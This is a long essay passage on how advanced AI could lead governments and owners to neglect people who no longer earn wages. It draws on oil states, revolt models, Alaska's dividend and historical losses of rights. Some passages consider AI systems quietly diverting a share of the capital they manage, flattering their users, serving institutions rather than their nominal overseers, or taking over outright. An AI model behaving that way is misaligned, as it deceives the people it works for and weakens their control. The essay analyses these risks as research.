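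Oil states also depend on foreign customers, which gives other governments some influence over them, as American sanctions on Iranian oil have shown. A country that used its AI mainly at home would be harder to pressure. This may make little difference to ordinary people, because buyers have seldom asked how oil states treat their citizens. American companies, for example, developed most of Equatorial Guinea's oil fields while the country was a dictatorship.

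A far more important difference is that AI would also take away most other work if it outcompeted people at nearly everything. An oil boom can hurt other industries by making the currency too strong, but people in Equatorial Guinea can still farm, trade or find a job abroad, and their government still needs clerks, nurses and soldiers. If a government can neglect its people while they can still earn a living and it still needs them as soldiers, neglect seems more likely once neither is true.

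But most oil dictatorships were poor and had weak institutions when the money arrived, whereas AI is developing mainly in rich countries with working courts and tax offices. In this respect, the United States is more like Norway than Oman. China also has a capable state, but it lacks the competitive elections that seem to have helped protect people in India and Colombia.

Norway had other advantages that the United States lacks. It claimed the resources under its seabed in 1963, before anyone had found oil there, and it could tax oil companies' profits at up to 78% because the fields could not move abroad. American AI companies already own their technology, have money to spend on politics and can build some of their data centres elsewhere. Norway also had time, because nearly everyone went on working and voting as before during the 27 years between finding oil and making the first deposit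 into its fund in 1996.

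## How governments could come to neglect people they no longer need

A rich democracy would have to change a great deal before it stopped supporting its own voters. Drago and Laine (*The Intelligence Curse*, 2025), Carvalho (*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, 2025), and Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could bring about such a change. Together, their overlapping arguments amount to five steps, each of which depends on a premise that could be false.

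1. States come to live on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes from workers. This requires AI to take over most paid work.
2. Spending on people stops paying for itself. This matters only if governments support people largely because they get something back.
3. Strikes and revolts lose their force. Machines would have to replace police and soldiers as well as workers.
4. AI companies gain influence over laws and public opinion. A few companies would have to control AI that everyone else depends on.
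5. Each change makes the next one easier. Resistance would have to stay too weak to stop the process.

Governments could come to neglect people without anyone planning it. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a series of short-sighted decisions, each of which may seem reasonable when a government or company makes it.

### When people stop paying their way

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, as workers or taxpayers, and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. For example, some Silicon Valley companies do their employees' laundry because they need to keep good programmers.

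Governments also get a financial return on schools and hospitals, since educated and healthy workers pay more tax. If machines take over those workers' jobs, the return disappears, much as it does for a ruler whose revenue comes from oil.

Drago and Laine apply similar reasoning to jobs that some people expect to survive because customers prefer humans. Parents may always want human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. They suggest watching where tax revenue comes from as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. If that figure rose towards the share that oil supplies in Norway or Saudi Arabia, they would conclude that the intelligence curse was taking hold. A consumption tax could hide the change, because shoppers would pay it with money that came from AI profits.

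People might also become less productive because they expect to lose their jobs. Carvalho gives the example of an AI system that improves from beating 50% of programmers to beating 85%. Fewer students then bother to learn programming well, so the same system might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. As a counterexample, he mentions that after an AI system defeated a champion at the board game Go in 2016, players studied its moves and got better.

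The second step's premise is only partly true today. Governments already spend much of their social budgets on pensioners, who will never repay the money. Pensioners vote, workers expect to grow old, and most people think supporting the old is right. If governments no longer earned a financial return from spending on people, schools would therefore be at greater risk than pensions, and general neglect would not follow unless people also lost their influence over those in power.

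Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, raises a more basic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own capital and receive the income from it. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could easily tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

This is a good answer to the worry that the money would be out of reach, but it doesn't explain why a government would keep paying it out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation, but one that instead pays them an income out of AI profits has economic leverage over them. A reply below Davidson's notes adds that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner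 who loses their pension might.

Carvalho thinks some of the money could escape taxation. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its employees' wages and the things it buys. If the family converts the factory to make robots, and the robots grow its food, make its clothes and clean its house, there are no sales or wages left to tax. This seems exaggerated, because even a very rich family would struggle to make its own chips and medicines. A tax on land or machines would also still work, since it doesn't depend on sales. But the example shows that consumption taxes are weak if the rich stop buying things from other people.

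### A revolt by people without wages

Strikes would probably lose their power in some occupations before others. Growiec and colleagues suggest that automating manual work may take longer than automating mental work, so a shortage of robots could benefit manual workers for a while. Electricians could still shut down a data centre after a strike by accountants had become pointless. Once robots could do the electricians' work too, people would have to rely on votes, protest and, as a last resort, revolt.

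In the earlier example of a revolt, the average income was 100, and the poor, who made up nine tenths of the population, earned 50 each. A successful revolt gave each of them 77.8, so a revolt needed a 64% chance of success to be worth the risk. Now suppose output is still 100 per head but wages are zero. The owners, a tenth of the population, receive 1,000 each and the poor receive nothing. The poor now gain on average from a revolt with any chance of success, because they have no income to lose if it fails.

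To prevent a revolt, the owners must pay each poor person at least as much as a revolt would be worth on average. If p is its chance of success, this is 77.8p. With λ for the poor's share of the population, Y for average income and μ for the fraction of output that survives a revolt, the general formula is

payment = pμY / λ,

and the total cost is a share pμ of output.

| Chance of success | Least payment per poor person | Cost as a share of output | Income when the poor earned 50 |
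|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62.2 | 56% | 62.2 |
| 50% | 38.9 | 35% | 50 |
| 20% | 15.6 | 14% | 50 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 3.5% | 50 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.7% | 50 |

People without wages have more reason to revolt than before, but they may still end up with far less. Wages used to guarantee them an income of 50 even when they posed no threat. Now their share of output depends on the balance of force between them and the owners, not on how much they need or how much the owners could afford to give.

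Growth raises the payment people receive only if their chance of a successful revolt doesn't fall as fast as output rises. If output rose tenfold and the chance stayed at 5%, the payment would rise from 3.9 to 38.9. But if surveillance and drones cut the chance from 50% to 5% over the same period, the payment would stay at 38.9 and people would get none of the growth.

The table also shows how much repression could be worth to the owners. If output stays constant, reducing the chance of a successful revolt from 50% to 5% saves them 31.5% of output. Spending 10% of output on police robots would therefore be well worth it for them if it achieved this reduction.

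Promises are worth less without wages too. Suppose people can revolt in only one year out of ten. The owners promise to tax all incomes at 60% and share out the revenue, but everyone knows they will pay only in years when a revolt is possible. When people earned 50, living under that promise was worth as much as a steady income of 54. Without wages, it is worth 8.7, because people get nothing in the other years. In reality, years without a threat of revolt might be rare, since hungry people can't wait long for a better opportunity.

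The model leaves out a great deal, including elections, courts and compassion. It treats the owners as one person, although some might side with the public. Like the earlier version, it assumes that everyone who would gain from a revolt joins in. It also assumes that the rebels can run the machines they capture. If the owners could lock the AI systems so that only 10% of output survived, the payment when a revolt has a 50% chance of success would fall from 38.9 to 5.6. But people who had no hope of taking over might still be able to do enough damage that the owners would prefer to pay them.

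Drago and Laine accept that revolts have pushed some oil-rich rulers into building welfare states, but they don't count this as breaking the resource curse, because the rulers still have no other reason to invest in people. They also cite research by McInnes and co-authors on how weapons shaped ancient societies. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could use it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Advanced AI chips seem more like bronze and cheap drones more like iron, so the comparison doesn't settle whether AI will concentrate power and wealth or spread them.

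David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects protest to provoke repression. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argues that governments can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40% of people had nothing else to do, he thinks the state would collapse unless it restricted them. Governments would also lose a practical reason to let people move freely, since they would no longer need people to get to work.

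Duvenaud also worries that people on a basic income would turn against one another. If the budget is fixed, one group can get more only if another gets less, and he compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He admits that they might instead join forces to demand a larger budget. Joining forces would be easier if everyone received the same payment, since no group could raise its own without raising everyone else's.

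### Companies that governments depend on

If workers lose the power to strike, AI companies may gain similar leverage over governments. Carvalho expects governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals to exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy and data. Governments would then help finance the companies and protect their models from theft, until the industry and the security services formed a partnership he calls the AI complex. As revenue from taxes on wages fell, governments would have to make a deal with the companies over taxes, and the companies would gain a say in how governments spend the money.

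The companies could also threaten to cut off a foreign country's access to their models, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. At home, they could give a critic a slightly worse model, and the critic would find this hard to prove.

Companies that buy AI could also be in a weak position. Suppose an insurer replaces 200 clerks, who each cost $50,000 a year, with an AI system that costs $1 million a year, saving $9 million a year. Once the clerks have gone and the insurer has reorganised its work around the system, the supplier could raise the price to almost $10 million before rehiring them became cheaper.

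This scenario depends on customers having no alternatives. Carvalho accepts that the danger would be much smaller if advanced AI were cheap to develop and run, and thinks this became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. But he warns that a few companies selling applications could still become dominant. In the 1990s, investors expected Cisco, which made internet equipment, to earn enormous profits, but Google, Facebook and Amazon gained more from the internet. Carvalho presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely bad outcome.

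Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with influence that can arise without any company seeking it. A politician might ask one AI system which law to pass, while another drafts it and a third interprets it. After some years, the law may be too complex for citizens to understand or challenge without AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will remove human judgement because it is slow and expensive. If an official takes two days to check a decision that software makes in a second, the agency has a good reason to drop the check. People would keep their votes and official positions but make fewer and fewer decisions.

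AI could also weaken a limit on how far harmful ideas spread. The Shakers, an American religious group that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideologies which badly harm their followers have usually spread less, because they need those followers to spread them, but that AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even if it ruined everyone who believed it.

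Davidson agrees that this limit would weaken, but expects people's choices to provide another, because people who let AI products exploit them will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are doing well. Defenders of the paper point out that culture also shapes what people want, and that writers with hardly any money can influence very rich readers. Davidson's mechanism probably works better against an addictive app, where the damage shows within months, than against a political idea whose effects take decades to appear.

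### Whether anything would push back

Kulveit and colleagues argue that trouble in government, markets or culture can spread to the other two, although people tend to assume that the three keep one another in check. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking. Similarly, an AI company could use the money it earns by replacing workers to lobby against limits on replacing them, which could let it earn more.

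Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse. Job losses could also create unions, parties and protest movements that slow automation. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on AI companies, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost their work or their autonomy. Many of them would be highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, while China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly.

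This is a convincing objection to the idea that everyone would passively lose power at the same speed. It doesn't show that the resistance would succeed, and Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Timing would matter a great deal. An office workers' union can win a contract or a law if it acts while companies still need its members. Ten years later, it may have more members with a grievance but no leverage, because companies no longer need their work.

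Davidson argues that gradual change would leave time to understand the problem and respond, with the help of very capable AI, whereas a coup could be over before anyone had reacted. Davidson adds that presidents and company directors with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were about to lose control. Only a few governments and companies would have to agree to prevent this, and none of their leaders would want to lose power.

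In the discussion below Davidson's notes, one critic asks why today's leaders so often choose bad advisers. Another points out that leaders who would all gain from cooperating may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains, or may accept a deal that makes them rich for a hundred years and leaves AI in charge afterwards. Davidson himself suggests that customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and that a company may avoid building a truthful AI that would criticise the company's products. He still thinks the company's employees would want honest advice for their own use.

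Truthful advice protects people who receive it and can act on it, but it protects everyone else much less. For example, a president whose adviser reports that voters are losing their influence might be alarmed or might welcome the news. Similarly, the extra time mainly protects people who can use it, and those who lose their jobs first also lose some of their ability to do so.

### Power for a few people or for nobody

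Davidson grants that most people could lose power to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He doubts that those few would lose it too, as long as developers align AI systems, meaning that the systems do what the people in charge of them intend. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

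The main accounts therefore end with different people, or no people, in charge.

| Account | Who ends up with power | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Drago and Laine | States, AI companies and owners of land, energy and other resources | They stop needing ordinary people's work |
| Carvalho | A small human elite | AI companies grow together with the state, or owners cut their ties with everyone else |
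| Kulveit and colleagues | AI systems and institutions that people can't steer | Competition rewards whoever hands over the most decisions |
| Davidson | Most likely a few people, if AI is aligned | Those who control AI keep it loyal to them |

AI only has to obey its owners for a few people to take power from the rest. All humans would lose control only if AI systems held property of their own, in law or in practice, or failed to serve the people they work for. That failure can be quite small. Suppose people own all capital, AI systems manage it, and it grows by 10% a year. If the systems divert a fifth of each year's gain to other purposes, people's capital grows by only 8% a year. After 50 years people are 47 times richer but control 40% of the total. If the systems diverted nothing, people would still control all of it, though a few families might own most of it.

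Critics who side with the paper think governments could come to neglect people even without badly misaligned AI. In their view, AI systems that work for a government will serve the institution, and the people nominally in charge may end up approving whatever it does. They compare this to Britain, where the tax authority collects revenue in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it is spent. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice this and change the systems' goals. Another reader objects that kings rarely lost power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave way partly because they remembered those executions.

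Duvenaud uses the examples of kings and of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The aristocracy declined more peacefully than the kings did, but the wealth went to other people, so the example is better evidence that one elite can replace another than that everyone can lose control. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep receiving a small share of the machines' output forever. His estimate of a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 isn't for gradual disempowerment alone, because he thinks the most likely course is some disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a faster takeover.

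The two outcomes could feel similar to a family without wages, since in both the family depends on someone or something that doesn't need it, but the remedies differ. Carvalho, who fears a human elite, wants stronger competition policy, some legislators chosen by lottery, and national AI systems outside the United States. These measures could stop a few people from controlling AI, but they would do little about AI that nobody controlled. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough either, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

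### Acemoglu's warnings in 2026

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who developed the revolt model with James Robinson, thinks democracy could fail well before AI can do everything. Angelo (2026), in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’ warns U.S. democracy won’t survive*, quotes him saying that if the country keeps destroying jobs and creating more inequality, "U.S. democracy is not going to survive". Acemoglu says the United States may need wealth taxes, but that taxing the rich is not enough because workers of all skill levels need to take part in growth. He therefore wants companies to develop AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

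Acemoglu's warning challenges the reassuring argument on political grounds. Taxes and transfers could give people enough to live on and still leave them without the role in the economy that he thinks democracy needs. But his warning is hard to test against current job losses. Angelo reports that American companies laid off 1.2 million people in 2025, up 58% on the previous year, and that a little over 50,000 of those layoffs, about 4%, were directly related to AI.

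Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replies in the same article that new technology has always destroyed some jobs and led to better ones, and that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. His argument from history is reasonable if AI still needs people to work with it, but it gives little reassurance if AI can do the new jobs too.

Acemoglu blames the loss of faith in democracy on more than AI. Pitchfork Economics' *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, a podcast episode about his new book of the same name, links it to inequality and the declining power of workers. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, he also discusses what liberals got wrong. If he is right, AI will reach countries whose institutions are already weaker than Norway's were when it found oil. While their votes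 still counted, people who had lost their jobs and their trust in government might then elect leaders who promised to protect them but went on to weaken the courts and elections.

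## Whether votes, law and ownership hold without economic leverage

Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, but poor people there can still vote and the National Health Service still treats them. These protections can therefore outlast the state's need for soldiers, which was one of the conditions that produced them. However, Britain has continued to need these people as workers and taxpayers, so its history doesn't show whether the protections would last if the state no longer needed them at all.

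Protection lasts partly because officials follow rules without asking who benefits. A clerk pays a pension because the law requires it, and a minister who wanted to stop the payment illegally would need many officials to go along. Suppose each of 100 officials will refuse an unlawful order only if they expect at least 50 others to refuse. The order fails if they all expect refusal and succeeds if they all expect obedience, even if their private opinions are the same in both cases. Elections and court rulings help because all 100 officials learn from them at the same time who has the right to give orders. Ova makes the related point that protest becomes harder to organise when personalised news feeds leave people unsure what others have seen.

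After the 2020 presidential election, Democratic and some Republican officials blocked attempts to change the result in key American states, and judges from both sides upheld their decisions. In *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, the political scientist Robert Kaufman (2025) attributes much of this to the country's decentralised elections, which no single official controls.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a LessWrong essay, argues that votes, law and ownership depend indirectly on wages, because the powerful keep to the rules only while they need other people. In its account, institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, until those in charge gradually discovered what they could get away with. One reader replies that even if labour were worthless, a democracy would be much more stable than past monarchies, since it has fewer plausible challengers and a better way to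 settle who rules next. The reader also doubts that American democracy survives mainly because labour's share of income is 60% rather than zero.

### People who already produce little

Rich countries already support millions of people who do no paid work, for reasons that differ from group to group.

Pensioners vote in large numbers. In the 2024 US election, about 75% of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Younger voters also gain from pensions, because they expect to grow old and because pensions spare them from supporting their parents. The law protects pensions less than many Americans believe. In 1956 the government deported Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his Social Security pension although he had paid contributions for 19 years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that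 workers have no property right to future benefits. Congress could therefore cut pensions at any time, and voters are the main thing stopping it.

Children cannot vote, so they rely on their parents, on general goodwill and on the expectation that they will work one day. In 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit to as much as $3,600 per child and extended the full amount to the poorest families. Child poverty fell to 5.2% by the Census Bureau's broader measure. Congress let the increase lapse after a year, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. Other pandemic payments also ended, so the lapse accounts for only part of that rise. Congress still seems very unlikely to treat pensioners, who can vote, the same way.

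People with severe disabilities from birth are the hardest test, because many will never earn a wage or cast a vote. Family ties and conscience explain most of their support, though it also helps that any voter could have an accident or a disabled child. The support is often meagre. The main US benefit for disabled people with little work history pays a single person at most $994 a month in 2026, and recipients lose it if they have more than $2,000 in savings. Congress last raised that limit in 1989, and it would now be more than $5,000 if it had kept up with prices.

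A government can also turn against such people. In 1940 and 1941 the Nazi government murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in gas chambers, after years of propaganda about the cost of their care. Bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the killings in a sermon in August 1941. Hitler, who needed public support for the war, halted the gassings that month, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and poison until 1945. Moral objections had some effect, and they had more when the regime needed the people making them.

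If machines did all the work, pensioners would no longer have working children with influence over employers and the state. In other ways, people without jobs would be better placed than any of today's dependants. They would make up most of the electorate, nearly every family would share their needs, and no one else would have to work longer to support them. These advantages would be large as long as elections still decided who controls the taxes.

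### Rights that failed

Voters and governments have often taken rights away from people when someone else stood to gain. The Fifteenth Amendment, adopted in 1870, forbids American states to deny anyone the vote because of race. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana still fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced literacy and property tests. Jackson Giles, a Black man, asked the Supreme Court to order Alabama officials to register him and other Black men. The court refused in 1903, partly because it saw no way to enforce such an order against a hostile state, and told him to seek help from politicians.

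The economist Suresh Naidu estimates that disenfranchisement cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23%, with no clear effect on white schools. Local control of elections, which protected the 2020 result, had earlier helped make disenfranchisement possible. Kaufman acknowledges that states used their powers to violate the rights of Black Americans and Native Americans.

This history also counts against the idea that people are safe while others need their work. Southern landowners depended heavily on Black workers. That dependence gave them more reason to deny those workers the vote, because without it the workers could do little about laws that tied them to their employers.

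The dispossession of the Cherokee is closer to a future in which machines compete with people for land, because settlers wanted Cherokee territory and had little use for Cherokee labour. The Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia kept giving the land to white citizens by lottery, and in 1838 federal troops began to force out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

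Individual ownership did not protect Native American land. From 1887, Congress divided land that tribes had held in common, gave plots to families and opened much of the rest to settlers. Many families later lost their plots through sales, debts and unpaid taxes. Native American holdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. People could likewise lose their shares in AI companies if they were free to sell them.

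White voters could support these policies without fearing they would be targeted next, because the law divided people by race. A jobless majority would be harder to single out. Politicians could still divide it by citizenship, birthplace or past contributions, and offer each group a larger payment at the others' expense.

### The record of rich democracies

The best evidence for optimism is that rich democracies have rarely collapsed. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had failed in a country with an income above $6,055 per person, Argentina's level shortly before its 1976 coup. That figure is in 1985 prices and is very roughly $18,000 today. Przeworski later found that between 1951 and 1999, a democracy with an income below $1,000 per person had an 8.9% chance of failing in any given year, compared with 1.3% for one with an income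 between $3,001 and $6,055.

Later studies mostly agree. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that democracies have more often survived backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken the institutions that limit them, than broken down. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimates an extremely low risk of breakdown for the United States. Przeworski's model puts the risk at 1 in 1.8 million a year, according to diary entries quoted in the blog post *Adam Przeworski*. But he adds that neither his theory nor his statistics equip him to understand current events there.

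The latest data on backsliding are much less comforting. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. For the first time in over 50 years, it does not class the United States as a liberal democracy, one where courts and legislatures effectively limit the government. It reports that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were backsliding, and that six of the ten new cases were in Europe and North America, including Italy and Britain.

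American elections can still remove people from power. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress from the president's party (Bickerton 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). Wealth seems to do more to keep a country from losing its elections altogether than to protect its courts and press. *Democratic decline is a global phenomenon, even in wealthy nations* (Dean 2024) describes research that found episodes of democratic decline in nearly 40 countries since 1990, half of them richer than the level at which scholars had thought democracies were safe.

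*Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) finds that inequality predicts this kind of erosion more consistently than income does. According to a summary in AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, the link appeared in more than 100 statistical models, and being an old democracy gave little protection. If full automation raised inequality as far as Trammell and Patel expect, countries would be well outside the range of these data. Somewhat reassuringly, Kaufman finds that conflicts over redistribution explain only a limited number of the democratic breakdowns since the 1970s.

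Both the hopeful and the worrying figures come from economies that needed workers. In these studies, countries with higher national income also tend to have literate people, a large middle class, many kinds of private business and a government that taxes all of them. Full automation could raise income per person while eliminating middle-class wages. Kaufman mentions that scholars customarily make an exception for countries whose wealth comes mainly from oil, and the same exception might apply to income from AI.

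One explanation of the pattern could still apply. People in a rich country have more to lose and less to gain by fighting for power. An extra $5,000 a year changes life far more for a family on $10,000 than an extra $500,000 does for a family on $1 million, but defeat in a civil war could leave either family with nothing. So a billionaire would have good reason to accept an election result and a higher tax. That reason weakens if machines make seizing power easy and nearly certain to succeed.

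### Whether voters would ask for the money

Keeping the vote helps people without wages only if they use it to demand support. In 1981 the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard predicted that greater inequality would lead to more redistribution, because the voter in the middle of the income distribution decides elections. In a simple version of their model, the state taxes all income at a rate t and shares the revenue equally, while the tax destroys t²/2 of average income. If Y is the average income and y the middle voter's income, that voter ends up with

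(1 − t)y + (t − t²/2)Y,

which is highest at t = 1 − y/Y. A middle voter who earns 80% of the average wants a 20% tax, and one who earns half the average wants 50%. If automation cut the middle voter's income to 5% of the average, the preferred tax would be 95%, and it would give that voter about half the average income.

This prediction has matched real voters' behavior poorly. Most estimates show that income inequality in the United States has risen since 1980, yet the top federal income tax rate has fallen from 70% to 37% over the same period. Finland redistributes far more than the United States, although the two countries have similar income inequality before taxes and transfers.

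People who lose their jobs to machines may also want something other than money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) starts from the puzzle that automation has tended to increase support for right-wing populist parties, even though many of them do not favour larger welfare payments. Welfare payments to displaced workers have not prevented this. One explanation is that jobs also provide purpose, company and status, which these payments do not replace.

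Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for the pay. Most would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. Workers who cared mainly about pay were the most in favour of redistribution. Among those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, the belief that politics is "rigged" rose most steeply in people who valued work for reasons other than pay. Respondents were imagining the loss of jobs they still had, and the survey, which Google DeepMind supported, can't show what caused their political views. But it gives a plausible reason why millions of newly unemployed voters might prefer a leader who promised to bring back their jobs, or blamed foreigners, to one who offered a basic income.

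Voters could change their minds about wealth taxes once their jobs were clearly not coming back. Astral Codex Ten suggests that they oppose these taxes today because they think capitalism is needed for growth, and that they would be less forgiving towards immortal plutocrats who did no work. That seems likely if people can see who owns the machines and still trust the state to share the money. Once the state starts paying them, they also have a specific payment to defend, as retired voters do now.

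### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans have received such a payment since 1982. In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow through the state's new pipeline, voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of mineral royalties and similar revenue into a Permanent Fund. The state can spend the fund's investment earnings, but it cannot spend the principal without another amendment.

Alaska's first dividend plan would have paid long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled this discriminatory, so everyone eligible received $1,000. State law then set a formula that takes 21% of the fund's total net income over the last five years and divides half of that equally among residents. If income were steady, about 52.5% of each year's earnings would go to dividends. The payment soon became very popular, and in a 1999 advisory vote about 83% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings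 to pay for government.

Oil prices fell sharply in the mid-2010s, and Alaska ran short of money. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under the formula, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of it. Overriding the veto would have taken the votes of three quarters of the legislators. Each resident got $1,022, about half what they had expected.

One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the state to pay the full Permanent Fund dividend (PFD) whatever the governor thought. The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not money coming out. The dividend therefore has to compete for funding every year like any other program.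 One plaintiff complained that the governor and the legislature could now ignore the formula, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

They have done so ever since. In 2025 residents received $1,000 instead of the roughly $3,800 they would have received under the formula, according to Bohrer's *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (2025). KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) calls this the smallest dividend in the state's history after adjusting for inflation. The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The fund is intact and holds $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's 740,000 residents.

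Since 2018 the fund's earnings have helped pay for schools and other services, so the missing money did not go to a small elite. The journalist Larry Persily argues in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer* (Juneau Empire, 2026) that full dividends would cost about twice what the state spends on public schools. But Alaska has no state income or sales tax, so smaller dividends put the cost of those services disproportionately on the poor. In 2025 a family of four received $11,200 less than it would have under the formula. This was 28% of income for a family earning $40,000 and 2.8% for one earning $400,000.

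Politicians have campaigned on restoring the full dividend. Mike Dunleavy won two terms as governor on that promise and proposed a full dividend in every budget, but the legislature always approved much less. In 2026 the Republican candidate, Bernadette Wilson, told Alaskans that they were owed thousands of dollars. She got 28.1% of the vote in November and lost to the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who got 50.8%. The dividend was only one issue in that election. *Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins wins race for Alaska governor, replaces a Republican* (Stone, 2026) also mentions school closures, rising prices and a looming shortage of natural gas.

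Walker, the governor who made the original cut, ran again in 2026 and proposed to end the dividend in return for a single payment of $10,000. KYUK's *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* (2026) puts the cost at about $6.2 billion, roughly what would be left in the account the legislature can spend by majority vote. At an interest rate of 5%, $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000, and $3,800 a year is worth $76,000. Someone who thought politicians would soon abolish the dividend might still take the $10,000.

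### Making promises early

Alaska's constitution has protected the Alaska Permanent Fund for 50 years, but the yearly payment to residents was protected only by an ordinary law, which failed when the state badly needed the money. A government that wanted to guarantee payments from AI income should therefore write the payments into the constitution and require them to be made without a yearly vote.

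Suppose a new legislature meets every two years, and each has a 10% chance of containing a majority that wants to cut the payment. The payment then has a 7% chance of surviving 50 years. If the constitution requires a larger majority to cut it, and only 2% of legislatures would have one, the chance rises to 60%.

Such a rule also makes mistakes harder to correct. Alaskan legislators from both parties say the old formula is no longer realistic. If it had been in the constitution, the state might have had to close more schools or introduce new taxes. Linking payments to a fixed percentage of the fund's value would be safer than promising a specific amount. AI companies could also use constitutional rules to protect themselves, such as a limit on taxing capital.

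The strongest reason to act early is that people can still bargain. Dockworkers, for example, could demand shares in the company that automates their port. The owners could break the agreement once the workers have gone, but they would have to repeal a right or seize property in public, which would give voters, judges and officials a clear moment to resist. Without an agreement, the owners could keep the shares without taking any public action.

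Early promises are therefore likely to work better against gradual neglect than against people who control the police and would gain a great deal by breaking them. The Cherokee had treaties and a Supreme Court ruling, and were still forced off their land. Alaskans lost much of their dividend while they had jobs and votes, under a government that obeyed its courts, so even under a friendly state people may need firmer protection than a popular program and an ordinary law.

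### Whether title still means anything

Shares would give people a property right, but *The benevolence of the butcher* objects that shares are only pieces of paper, which a handful of people could ignore if they controlled the machines. A reply in the discussion points out that rich owners also depend on legal title, since a billionaire owns a warehouse only because courts and police will side with whoever has the title. If AI systems reliably obeyed whoever had formal authority over them, the government would benefit at least as much as the owners, since it formally controls the army and has the power to tax.

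Rich owners therefore have some reason to defend everyone's title, including that of small shareholders. Suppose ordinary citizens own 20% of all companies and one rich owner has 10%. If the rich owners seize the citizens' shares and divide them in proportion, this owner's stake rises to 12.5%. But the seizure also shows that title is no longer safe. If r is the chance that stronger owners later take this stake too, the owner gains on average only if

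12.5(1 − r) > 10,

which means that r must be below 20%. If citizens owned half of everything, the owner would gain whenever r was below 50%. In general, the seizure pays if r is smaller than the share that citizens own. Rich owners' common interest in secure property would therefore protect a small public holding better than a large one, although people without wages would need a large one. It would also fail if the owners could draw a line that they trusted, as American settlers did when they took Native American land without fearing for their own farms.

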